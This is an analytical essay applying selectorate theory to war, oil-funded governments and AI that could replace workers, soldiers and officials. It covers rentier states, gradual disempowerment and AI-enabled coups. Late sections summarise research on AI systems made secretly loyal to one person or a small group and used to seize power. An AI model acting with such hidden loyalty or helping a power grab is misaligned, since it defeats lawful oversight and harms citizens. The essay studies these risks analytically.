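Selectorate theory holds that democratic leaders are cautious about war because they fear losing office after a defeat. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans challenged this in 2010, arguing that a war's outcome has relatively little effect on whether democratic leaders stay in office. They also argued that losing office is less dangerous for these leaders than for dictators, who may face exile, prison or death.

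In their model, these facts make democratic leaders more willing to offer concessions. Suppose a concession raises a democratic leader's risk of losing office by five percentage points, and losing office is as bad for her as losing 20 units of wealth. Her expected loss from the concession is one unit. If the same concession raises a dictator's risk by ten points, and losing office is as bad for him as losing 100 units, his expected loss is ten. The democratic leader may therefore settle a dispute in which the dictator would rather fight.

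Debs and Goemans found that their model predicted which kinds of autocracy were more involved in wars, and they also offered it as an explanation of the democratic peace. Their model and selectorate theory explain the same pattern with nearly opposite assumptions. In selectorate theory, democratic leaders avoid war because they have much to lose from a defeat, while in Debs and Goemans's model they avoid it because they have little to lose from a compromise.

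The theory's developers, by contrast, maintain that defeated democratic leaders lose office more often than defeated autocrats. Both claims can be true. Suppose a democratic leader has a 40 percent chance of losing office over the next few years if she settles a dispute and a 50 percent chance if she loses a war, while an autocrat's chances are 10 and 30 percent. The democratic leader is more likely to fall after a defeat, but losing rather than settling raises her risk by only 10 points, compared with 20 for the autocrat.

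A leader's caution depends on these changes in risk. If victory would make the autocrat completely safe, he should fight only if his chance of winning is at least 67 percent. If victory would also make the democratic leader completely safe, she could fight with a chance of only 20 percent, so she would be less cautious than he is. Victory seldom protects democratic leaders that well. Winston Churchill, for example, lost the British election of 1945. If victory raised her chance of staying in office from 60 to only 65 percent, she would also need a 67 percent chance of winning. To test the theory's explanation, researchers therefore have to count how many defeated leaders fall and also estimate what would have happened to those leaders after a settlement and after a victory.

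War can also endanger a leader before it is decided. Jeff Carter argued that raising troops and money for a war is more politically damaging for democratic leaders than for dictators, according to Knowt's *The Political Cost of War Mobilization in Democracies and Dictatorships Summary*. Democratic leaders depend on a public that prefers social spending, while dictators depend on elites who favour military spending. Carter found support for this in data from 1950 to 2001 and presented it as a challenge to research in which wars were no more politically damaging for democratic leaders.

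Carter's finding points to another reason for democratic leaders to avoid wars, especially long and expensive ones. It is harder to reconcile with the prediction that they will spend more once a war has started. The R/W rule assumes that money for the war would otherwise have gone to supporters as private goods. If that money would have paid for hospitals and pensions, a large coalition gives up much more. Democratic leaders may still fight harder because they need to win, but the effort itself hurts them politically.

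### How well each prediction has held up

The best-established pattern is that democracies rarely fight each other, but other theories also explain it, so it is weak evidence for selectorate theory in particular. The theory's predictions about what leaders choose are a better test. The table lists these predictions from best to least supported.

| Prediction | Support | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
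| Large-coalition leaders fight only when the odds are good | Fairly strong | Other theories also predict caution |
| Autocrats start more disputes as they become established | Moderate | The rise seems to stop after about 11 years |
| Large-coalition leaders try harder in long wars | Moderate | Mobilization may cost them support |
| Large-coalition leaders demobilize more slowly | Limited | Lobbying by arms makers could also explain it |
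| Small-coalition leaders seek land rather than policy | Limited | The 2006 test of war aims found only "some support" |
| Established autocrats become more frequent targets | Little or none | Their odds of becoming a target hardly change |

The first prediction is better supported because it concerns a specific choice that the theory's developers could compare across many wars, and the result held under different measures of the odds. The prediction about established autocrats has newer and more extensive data, but it ranks lower because the study also compares different leaders with each other, so some of the apparent change may come from the kind of autocrat who survives.

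There is weaker evidence that coalition size itself, rather than democracy as a whole, produces any of these patterns, because most of the tests compare democracies with autocracies, which differ in many ways at once. If a president came to need far fewer supporters while elections, courts and newspapers stayed as they were, selectorate theory would predict less careful choices about war. Debs and Goemans's model would predict little change as long as she could still leave office safely. Weeks's argument implies that the effect would depend on whether the remaining supporters could remove her.

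## Government income without workers and the shrinking of coalitions

Farmers under a military regime are useful to the government but have no say in who rules. In a democracy, most retired people no longer work, yet parties compete for their support because a pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's. If AI took over every job in a democracy, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and W would stay as large as before until someone changed the voting rules or stopped obeying them.

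The argument that AI will shrink coalitions therefore holds only if people's usefulness is what stops leaders from shrinking them. History offers some support for this. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why elites gave ordinary people the vote and concludes that they did so largely because they needed soldiers, taxes and educated workers. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. But a group may keep the vote after the reason for granting it has gone. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, and did not take it back after the army demobilised.

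One explanation from selectorate theory is that members of a large coalition are usually worse off when it shrinks, so they resist. Losing their usefulness would matter if it made their resistance weaker or easier for the leader to overcome.

### How a leader responds to the threat of revolt

In the theory's original version, leaders fear only rivals who want to take over the existing system. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a revolutionary who promises to replace it with a democracy in which the leader needs the support of half the population. This gives public goods two new effects. Healthy, informed and mobile people produce more, which raises tax revenue. A free press and freedom of assembly make it easier to organise against the government.

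Residents revolt if the chance of success multiplied by what they would gain from it is greater than the cost of trying. Suppose the cost to each rebel is 10. The figures below are invented, but they follow the logic of the model:

| Situation | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Gain if it succeeds | Expected gain | Do people revolt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coalition, few public goods | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
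| Medium coalition, some public goods | 25% | 70 | 17.5 | Yes |
| Large coalition, many public goods | 60% | 12 | 7.2 | No |
| Medium coalition after cutting public goods | 10% | 90 | 9 | No |
| Medium coalition after adding public goods | 50% | 18 | 9 | No |

The danger of revolt is greatest under mid-sized coalitions. People under a small coalition are the unhappiest but can't organise, while people under a large one can organise but have little to gain. A leader with a mid-sized coalition can reduce the danger by making people less able to revolt or by giving them less reason to.

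In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, revolt threatens a leader whose coalition has between 39 and 662 members. A leader with 39 supporters provides 233 units of public goods, and one with 662 provides 465. A leader in between has to provide one of these two amounts. She prefers to cut public goods to 233 if she has up to 494 supporters, and to raise them to 465 if she has more. Cutting public goods strengthens the loyalty norm, so she can spend less on her supporters, but this advantage shrinks as the coalition grows and disappears at 494 members. These numbers depend on the values chosen for the example, so we can't use them to estimate how many supporters a real leader would need before she preferred reform.

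Cutting public goods also makes the country poorer, which is where workers' usefulness protects them. The government's revenue in this model is

R + N × t × f(g)

where R is its *free resources* (income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil rents or foreign aid), N is the number of residents, t is the tax rate and f(g) is what each resident produces when the government provides g units of public goods. Suppose residents produce 1,000 in total, the tax rate is 30 percent, and a crackdown would reduce production by a fifth. A government with no free resources would see its revenue fall from 300 to 240, a loss of 20 percent. One that also receives 700 from oil would see it fall from 1,000 to 940, a loss of 6 percent.

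Free resources also make revolt more attractive. Under a small coalition, the leader and her supporters keep most of the oil money. A democracy would spend much of it on public goods, so residents have more to gain from changing the system, and the leader has to cut public goods further to keep them from revolting. In most of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's simulations, more free resources widened the range of coalition sizes at which revolt threatens, and leaders continued to prefer cuts at larger coalition sizes.

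### Why supporters resist a purge

A leader who has survived by cutting public goods would also like to have fewer supporters to pay. Members of a large coalition have reason to oppose a modest cut in the coalition's size, as in the earlier example with a selectorate of 400. In a small coalition, the members who remained after a purge would gain from it, but members usually can't be sure who would remain.

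Suppose a leader plans to expel one member in five, and each expelled member would lose 80. The average member would accept the plan only if each survivor gained more than 20, because a four in five chance of gaining 20 just offsets a one in five chance of losing 80. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that the expected loss generally outweighs the gain. Members who expect to be expelled also have a strong reason to join a challenger immediately. The leader therefore has to hide both the plan and which members she likes least until it is too late for the victims to act.

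Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. On 22 July he called leading government figures to the headquarters of the ruling Baath party. On camera, he announced that he had discovered a plot against him, which most observers think he invented. He then read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators one at a time and told each to leave the room. As the officials realised what was happening, those he named became more reluctant to go, and armed guards had to take them out. The officials he had not named began to cheer. The regime later executed 22 of the 68, and Saddam had copies of the film distributed around Iraq.

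The threat of revolt can make a purge easier. Once the leader has cut public goods, private goods make up more of each supporter's reward, so survivors gain more when fewer people share them. In the example above, that might raise their gain from 15 to 25, enough for the average member to accept the risk. Residents outside the coalition have no reason to defend the victims, because they receive the same 233 units of public goods whether the leader has 400 supporters or 100. Free resources strengthen the effect because they make cutting public goods more attractive.

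A democratic leader can't shrink her coalition by purging individual members, because it consists of millions of voters whose ballots are secret. She would have to rig elections, ban the opposition or stop holding elections, and everyone would see at least some of this. So voters are harder to surprise than a small group of officials, although they also find it harder to act together.

### What oil and aid have done to governments

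Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model with data on oil exports and foreign aid. They counted a leader as threatened if protests, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had on balance become more common than five years earlier. They then looked at how civil liberties, access to radio, strikes and government transparency had changed five years later, using data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994.

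In the smallest coalitions, extra oil or aid worth 10 percent of national income was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in these public goods when the leader was under threat. In large coalitions, the association was not significant. Both results fit the model. But oil was also associated with fewer public goods in small coalitions whose leaders faced no growing threat, where the model predicts no effect. Oil may therefore reduce public goods partly through something other than the fear of revolt, or the measure of threat may be too crude, since leaders who are good at preventing protests would look safe in these data even if they had a great deal to fear.

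Oil exports had a small effect on coalition size (W). For threatened leaders with fairly small coalitions, extra oil exports worth 10 percent of national income reduced W after five years by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the scale has steps of 0.25, this is equivalent to about one country in twelve dropping a single step. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that oil does less harm in large coalitions, but this difference was statistically significant only when they measured institutions by the Polity democracy score instead of W. Aid was associated with more democracy when the leader was under threat and the coalition was already fairly large. In smaller coalitions it tended to be associated with less democracy, though not always significantly.

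Other researchers have found a similar pattern among autocracies. Wiens, Poast and Clark found in *The Political Resource Curse*, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, that growing dependence on resource income made an autocracy less likely to become democratic. Caselli and Tesei found in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability* that windfalls made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic but had almost no effect on deeply entrenched ones, presumably because secure dictators have little left to cut from their coalitions.

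### Whether oil states start more disputes

Oil states are the closest thing to a real test of how leaders treat other countries when their income doesn't depend on workers. In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, Colgan (2010) compared 170 countries between 1945 and 2001, defining a *petrostate* as one whose net oil exports are worth at least 10 percent of national income. Petrostates started militarized disputes at nearly twice the rate of other states but were targets only 30 percent more often. The usual explanation, that other countries attack them for their oil, therefore explains only part of the difference.

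Colgan argued that oil can make leaders either more or less willing to go to war. Oil income pays for weapons and lets leaders buy support, so they run less risk of losing office over a failed military venture. But it also gives them a reason to keep the peace, because war can interrupt exports. He expected oil to make war more likely on balance only if the leader already wanted to challenge other countries, as leaders who came to power by revolution often do. He called a government revolutionary if its leader had taken power through force or a mass uprising and then transformed at least three of seven areas of national life, such as property ownership or the relationship between state and religion.

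For an otherwise typical country, his estimates imply the following number of disputes started per year:

| Government | Without major oil exports | Petrostate |
|---|---|---|
| Not revolutionary | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Revolutionary | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Oil on its own did not make governments more aggressive. This fits Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, in which security makes it easier for a leader to start a dispute she wants for her own reasons but doesn't give her those reasons. According to Colgan, Kuwait had roughly as many people as Libya and at least as much oil and military equipment, but it behaved far less aggressively than Libya did under Muammar Qaddafi. Hagerdal (2021) makes the same point about Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are deeply autocratic but have started few disputes. All three are also American allies with fairly limited armed forces, so American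 protection may partly explain their caution.

Colgan's results are also a problem for explanations based on regime type. In his simplest comparison, more democratic countries started fewer disputes, but the link was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for revolutionary governments. This is less of a problem for selectorate theory than for some other theories, because it predicts that leaders with large coalitions will be choosy mainly about wars, and most of these disputes were much smaller.

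The effect of revolutionary oil states may come from a single war. In *Pax Petrolica?* (2021), Jang and Smith argue that the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–1988 produced the whole pattern and that the evidence otherwise favours an "oil peace". According to Colgan's *Oil and War* (2021), the effect was no longer statistically significant once Jang and Smith added a variable marking the 18 yearly observations of the two countries during the war. Colgan's original study had only 125 yearly observations of revolutionary petrostates, so 18 is a large share to set aside. He had already checked that his results held when he left out Iran or Iraq, but he dropped countries one at a time, so one side of the war always stayed in the data.

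Changes in oil prices offer another test because they alter a government's income without altering its leader, but the evidence conflicts. Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, found that petrostates had more disputes when prices were high. Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil Prices and International Conflict*, found the opposite. They estimated that a rise from a fairly low to a fairly high price cut the number of disputes each petrostate started from 0.025 to 0.012 a year. Petrostates were more likely to start disputes with one another when prices were low, perhaps because they were competing for a smaller market.

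Oil can also cause conflict simply because states want it. *Claimability in International Relations* (Kikuta 2026) used records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells to compare places where drillers found large deposits with places where they looked and did not. Discoveries in general had no significant effect on conflict between states, but in areas that more than one state could claim under international norms, they raised the likelihood of conflict by about 12 percentage points. States fought over the territory that held the oil, and extra income cannot have made their leaders bolder, because the discoveries in these areas did not increase government revenue.

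None of this research measures who expected to gain from a dispute, so it can't show whether oil money makes private-benefit wars more common. It gives little support to the simpler claim that leaders who don't need workers' taxes will start more wars. It gives more support to the claim that oil money helps an already aggressive leader act, but that evidence depends heavily on two countries.

### The comparison of AI income with oil

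*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI will make governments less dependent on their citizens. It argues that states serve people's interests partly because people vote and protest, and partly because states have always needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does most of the work, it will also generate most of the tax revenue, and governments will have less reason to educate people or let them take part in politics. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Governments would adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper administration and competition with other countries, and people's influence would shrink as they did.

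Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It taxes its people little, so they take less part in politics, and it uses that income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison and say that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens, who live comfortably but don't have much say in who rules. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies of this kind might be the most stable of all, because they would also be popular.

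Selectorate theory supports part of the argument. If a leader already has a small coalition, income from AI would mean that she loses a smaller share of her revenue when she restricts the press and public meetings, just as oil income does. AI could reduce that share further, because oil income comes on top of what citizens produce, while AI would replace much of what they produce. The government in the earlier example collects 30 percent of what its residents produce, and a crackdown would cut their production by a fifth. With oil, its revenue fell by 6 percent. If AI brings in 970 and residents now produce only 100, the crackdown reduces its revenue from 1,000 to 994, or by 0.6 percent.

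The theory gives less support to the claim about democracies. A president who needs 35 million votes has to please those voters wherever the tax money comes from. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that elections could continue while mattering less, as politicians come to rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. Voters would lose influence, but the winning coalition would stay the same size, since they could still vote the president out. W would shrink only if she could safely ignore or rig the vote. Kulveit and colleagues do say that governments would find it easier to take power back from citizens who contribute little, and that is the part of their argument that selectorate theory can test.

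### Who would collect the income

Oil strengthens rulers partly because they usually control it. Colgan tested whether ten other minerals, including copper, iron and gold, affected conflict as oil does, and found no evidence that they did. He suggested that ownership might explain the difference, since state-owned companies run most of the oil industry but not most other mining. The test is weak because only seven yearly observations combined a revolutionary government with large mineral revenues.

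Research on democracy supports the same conclusion. Andersen and Ross argue that an influential study found no harm to democracy from oil partly because it assumed the relationship between the two had stayed the same for 200 years. The damage appears mainly after governments took over the oil rents in a wave of nationalizations, and Lall's results support this account.

Private companies own most of the leading AI models, so the income goes first to them. Irwin and colleagues point out that these companies can move their profits to countries with low taxes by transferring ownership of software and other intangible assets, as digital companies already do. A government could then lose its workers' taxes without gaining much from AI. In a formula that Irwin and colleagues take from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share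 of national income, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxes reduce the labour income people earn or report. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of national income, the limit is about 46 percent. If they receive 10 percent, it is less than 10 percent. If a government in that position couldn't tax AI, it would be poor rather than independent, and its leader would have less to give supporters of any kind.

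This is a particular danger for countries that use AI but have no leading AI companies. Irwin and colleagues want governments to consider a *token tax*, a surcharge on AI use, collected in the customer's country. (A token is the small unit of text by which companies measure and bill AI use.) At a 10 percent rate, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. They want the tax in place before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens.

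A token tax could give a government income that requires little work from its people, which is what makes oil dangerous in the selectorate model. But Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, so the revenue would depend on people having money to spend. If that money came from the government, the tax would only recover some of what it had paid out. A ruler who wanted to live off AI while ignoring the population would do better to tax AI companies' profits or own the companies.

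Governments could still take that course, as many did with oil after private companies had built the industry. If they don't, leaders may come to depend on the owners of a few AI companies. A government that gets most of its revenue from five companies has to worry about whether they will leave, which would give their owners bargaining power but would not by itself remove any voter from the coalition. Their ability to leave could even help democracy. Von Knebel describes research suggesting that elites accept democracy more readily when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then can't tax it heavily. AI profits are much easier to move than data centres, so the comparison with oil may fit a country that hosts the data centres better than one whose companies only own the software.

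### Which public goods AI production needs

A country can produce oil under almost any government, as long as someone guards the wells. If AI production instead depended on the freedoms that help people organise, a crackdown would be expensive again. If restricting those freedoms also cut AI income by a fifth, the government's revenue in the earlier example would fall from 1,000 to 800, the same 20 percent loss as for a government funded entirely by workers' taxes.

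AI production needs some public goods, such as reliable electricity for data centres and courts that protect investors' property. But a ruler can provide both without allowing a free press or mass meetings. Skilled people are harder to do without. Von Knebel notes that they remain a bottleneck in AI development and that countries compete to recruit them. This gives a government some reason to offer the kind of life they want. This incentive protects a few thousand engineers more than the rest of the population, and the government may be able to hire them from abroad. It may also not last, since AI is taking over highly technical work such as chip design.

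The wider economy could still depend on open information. People find more uses for AI if they can start businesses and share what they learn, and a government that censors models may get less useful ones. The argument depends heavily on how much a crackdown would reduce output, which is unknown. In the example, the cost of a crackdown ranges from 0.6 to 20 percent of revenue, depending on the size of that reduction.

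### What happened in democracies with oil

Income without workers does not seem to be enough to shrink the large coalition that leaders must satisfy in a democracy. Caselli and Tesei found that resource windfalls had no effect on the political system when they occurred in democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Lall found that oil revenue had "antidemocratic" effects, which casts doubt on the political scientist Kevin Morrison's argument that it helps both dictatorships and democracies survive by letting them satisfy groups that threaten them. Von Knebel also cites research finding that countries with oil-based economies were more likely to return to authoritarian rule after trying democracy. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before Hugo Chávez became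 president in 1999, but the competitive elections did not last. He and his successor used the country's oil money while they weakened the institutions that could have removed them.

Even Norway is only a partial test of the AI argument. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and the government still needs them to run hospitals, pay taxes and serve in the army. If it cancelled an election, a general strike could stop much of the country. Voters in such democracies have kept their power after the government gained a second source of income, but no country's voters have yet had to keep it after losing the ability to strike.

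The comparison with oil is most worrying for countries between the two extremes, such as those that hold elections but whose leaders already partly control the courts and the press. Caselli and Tesei found that windfalls had the largest effects in moderately entrenched autocracies. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, leaders with medium-sized coalitions are the ones who both fear a revolt and still have freedoms to cut. AI income would give such leaders the means to shrink their coalitions if the government could collect it and production would continue through a crackdown.

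## Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

Voters can remove a president only because soldiers and officials stop obeying a president who has lost an election. Similarly, a general in a junta matters because his garrison obeys him. If machines did the work of these soldiers and officials and obeyed the leader directly, voters could lose their power over her even if election law stayed the same, and the general would have no troops to withhold.

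### What soldiers and officials can do to a leader

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, change sides, leak secrets or stage a coup. On 3 December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and 190 legislators reached the chamber and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it said the passive conduct of soldiers and police, together with citizens' resistance, had made the quick vote possible.

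Soldiers can also endanger a leader by doing nothing when someone else rebels. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Russian mercenary group Wagner, sent his fighters towards Moscow. They drove hundreds of kilometres while few ground troops tried to stop them, and turned back only after he made a deal with the government. Officials can do damage by leaking documents. In 1971, the analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers photocopies of a secret history of the Vietnam War, which showed that several American administrations had misled the public.

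Protesters also depend on these people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that a revolt has little chance unless the winning coalition at least stays neutral, because the coalition commands the state's weapons. In 2019, after weeks of mass protest in Algeria and Sudan, insiders removed Presidents Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir. The insiders could hope to keep their own positions by removing the president.

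Ordinary soldiers limit what members of the winning coalition can offer a leader, because a general's support is worth little if his conscripts won't fire. This is true even though an individual conscript is not a member of the coalition.

### Fear of revolt and fear of coups

Leaders try to reduce these dangers in advance. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each leader's risk of a revolution or a coup from conditions such as protests, economic growth, and the leader's health and time in office. They then tracked changes in the size of the winning coalition (W) over three years in 162 countries. Leaders at high risk of revolution tended to widen the coalition, while those at high risk of a coup tended to narrow it.

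A ten-percentage-point rise in the risk of revolution was associated with a coalition about 0.014 larger on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same rise in the risk of a coup was associated with one about 0.039 smaller. A leader who fears the public can calm it by answering to more people and providing more public goods. In the previous section's model, she could also cut public goods to make revolt harder, but the leaders in these data widened their coalitions on average. A leader who fears her own supporters can purge the ones she distrusts.

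The risk of a coup affected mid-sized coalitions most clearly, while the largest coalitions changed little in response to the risk of either a coup or a revolution. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith allowed the effect to vary with the size of the existing coalition, actual revolutions and coups had no consistent effect on coalition size. They argue that leaders usually act in time to prevent the events they fear.

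This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The estimates predict revolutions and coups poorly. Under the theory, this could be because leaders prevent the ones they see coming, but it could also be because the estimates are bad. Coalition size is also one of the conditions used to estimate the risks, so the two steps of the study are not fully independent.

Machines that obey one person would reduce a leader's fear of revolt. In the previous section's example of a medium coalition with some public goods, a revolt had a 25 percent chance of success, people would gain 70 if it succeeded, and each rebel lost 10 by trying. Suppose soldiers have a 40 percent chance of refusing to fire, and the revolt succeeds 60 percent of the time if they refuse and 2 percent of the time if they fire. Its overall chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 25 percent.

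If machines that never refuse orders replace the soldiers, the chance that a revolt succeeds falls to 2 percent, and the expected gain from revolting falls from about 17.5 to 1.4. People would have to gain more than 500 from a successful revolt for it to be worth trying. The leader no longer has to widen her coalition or add public goods to prevent one.

Once machines have replaced the army, no officer can lead troops in a coup against the leader, so she has less need to purge anyone in self-defence. However, she would still gain from having fewer supporters to pay, and a purge would be safer because those she expelled would have no troops to offer a challenger.

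Officers who expect machines to replace them have a reason to attempt a coup before that happens. Suppose an officer's career is worth 100 to him if he keeps it and 10 if a machine will soon take his post. A coup has a 30 percent chance of success, and he values success at 200 and failure at −50. The coup is therefore worth 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 50 = 25, which is more than 10 but less than 100, so he rebels only if he expects to be replaced. The leader could promise him a generous pension, but she would have little reason to keep paying it once she no longer needed him. She might therefore fear a coup most just before the machines remove the threat, and the 2022 findings suggest that she would respond by purging officers.

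Machines could also protect a leader who is dying. Human supporters are loyal partly because they expect years of rewards, so they look for a new patron when the leader falls seriously ill. Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years while the economy collapsed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think that his failing health, and the prospect that his wife would succeed him, finally turned the army and elite against him. A machine's obedience doesn't depend on future rewards, so its owner's illness would not weaken it.

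### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on them. AI systems could do all this work while being loyal to one person. Their argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

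Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI systems to be loyal to one person by default. But a head of state who legally commands the army has a plausible reason to demand that its AI systems obey her. Designers may also find it hard to specify what these systems should do when the president and the courts disagree about the law. In a war or another emergency, a government may deploy them before anyone has settled that question.

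They describe two other dangers. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that its official users don't detect. A few executives or officials could also have sole access to AI much better than everyone else's, which would give them an advantage in planning, persuasion and hacking. These dangers can threaten the leader too. The person who seizes power could be a company executive, so a leader who replaces her generals with AI may come to fear the people who trained it instead.

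A coup would not require a fully automated army, because small forces have seized power when other units did not intervene. Afterward, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped, and strikes would achieve little if AI did the strikers' jobs.

Selectorate theory suggests that a challenger who plans to replace everyone with machines would find it harder to recruit helpers. Someone who helps a challenger take over a junta already has only a small chance of receiving private goods later. Under this plan the chance is close to zero, so sensible helpers would demand their whole reward in advance. A plot that still needs many people would therefore struggle if they understood the plan. The danger is greatest if the plotter needs almost nobody from the start, or if the helpers believe they are only installing better software.

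In *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke argues that governments leave people alone when controlling them costs more than it brings in. Industrial and military automation makes people less valuable as workers and soldiers, while robotic police and AI surveillance make them cheaper to control. He makes an exception for knowledge work, because a government can't easily force people to think well and has to reward them instead. That exception protects fewer people as AI takes over more knowledge work.

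### Mass armies and the vote

If rulers gave people the vote because they needed soldiers, people might lose it when armies no longer need them. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied army sizes in 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. In "Technology and the Era of the Mass Army" (2014), they argue that railways let states move and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. They found little evidence for many historians' belief that the French Revolution was the turning point toward mass armies.

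This is good evidence that technology can end the need for mass armies, but the study measures the size of armies, not voting rights. The link between mass armies and voting rights comes from the research von Knebel reviewed, and it has many exceptions. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass army. Prussia conscripted its men but, until 1918, weighted their votes by how much tax they paid.

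Citizens generally kept the vote after mass armies ended. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam. It stopped drafting them in 1973 but kept the voting age at 18. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963, and Parliament lowered the voting age to 18 in 1969.

As soldiers became less important, governments may have done less for ordinary voters. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass mobilisation made heavy taxes on the rich seem fair because poorer people were risking their lives, and that this argument lost its force when the mass army disappeared. The top American income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. Politicians had other reasons to cut it, but the change is consistent with voters keeping their place in the coalition and receiving less for it.

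Black Americans in the South lost the vote. About 180,000 Black soldiers had served in the Union army during the Civil War, and the Constitution guaranteed Black men the vote in 1870. After the federal government stopped using troops to protect them, Southern states introduced rules that shut them out. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 four years later. The constitutional right was still in place, but the government had become less willing to enforce it, so the case is stronger evidence for the importance of enforcers than for the importance of army size.

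The history therefore does not show that rights fall when armies shrink, or that rights would survive if machines replaced soldiers. Soldiers in the smaller armies of the late twentieth century could still refuse to fire on a crowd, and the citizens who were no longer drafted still worked and paid taxes.

### How far replacement has gone

Ukraine and Russia have used drones on a larger scale than any armies before them, but both have still needed huge numbers of soldiers. President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's forces at 880,000 in January 2025. A few months earlier, President Vladimir Putin had ordered Russia's forces to grow to 1.5 million. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, but people steered them from a distance. On some drones, AI can replace the pilot for the last part of the flight by following the target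 after jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone. People still choose the target and launch the drone.

Both leaders also had to consider public opinion of the war and the government. When Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country, and he then relied mainly on volunteers attracted by large payments. In July 2025, Zelensky signed a law that weakened two anti-corruption agencies. After street protests and objections from the European Union, parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days later. Both leaders still needed people even with drones, although an autocrat who could fight without volunteers would save a great deal of money.

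AI has replaced more people in planning. Shyam Sankar is the technology chief of Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps the American military analyse intelligence and choose targets. He said that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has a commercial interest in this claim, but even a much smaller change would matter.

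If those 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent 4,000 hours on the plan, or four hours per strike. One person who does the same work in four hours has about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar denies that AI picks the targets, but nobody can examine a target carefully in 14 seconds. The number of people who might object to a strike or tell a journalist about it has also fallen from 50 to one.

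Ordinary office work has changed less. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official describes refusing to look at staff work that nobody has run through AI at least once. Another told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial AI model at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, where the official couldn't build AI agents or connect the software to email. These officials used AI to do their jobs faster, but they could still refuse to do the work.

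Staff numbers are a poor guide to whether AI is replacing officials. The Trump administration cut the federal civilian workforce sharply in 2025, but mostly by persuading people to resign and leaving posts empty. An AI system's official title can also mislead. In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister Edi Rama made an AI system called Diella a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts to end corruption. Government contracts are a standard private good, so a leader who really gave up control of them would lose a way to pay supporters. A leader who secretly controlled the system's choices could keep paying them without needing an official's cooperation.

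### Whether a leader would need new people

The main objection to the argument is that a leader with an automated army would still depend on the engineers who develop its software, the companies that supply its chips and the people who operate and repair it. They could become the new winning coalition.

The power of AI operators and chip makers depends on how quickly they could hurt the leader and how easily she could replace them. Operators could stop work today, but she can train new ones, and AI may eventually do their jobs. Chip makers are much harder to replace, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But the chips a leader already has will keep working for years, so refusing to sell her more would hurt her slowly. Many of these companies are also foreign. Foreign companies can pressure her as another government could, but they don't belong to the selectorate because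 they have no say in choosing her successor.

Developers may be the strongest candidates, because an army's software needs constant updates and few people can build the best systems. The leader couldn't easily threaten to replace them, so she would have to treat them very well, like the king with only 20 nobles in the earlier example.

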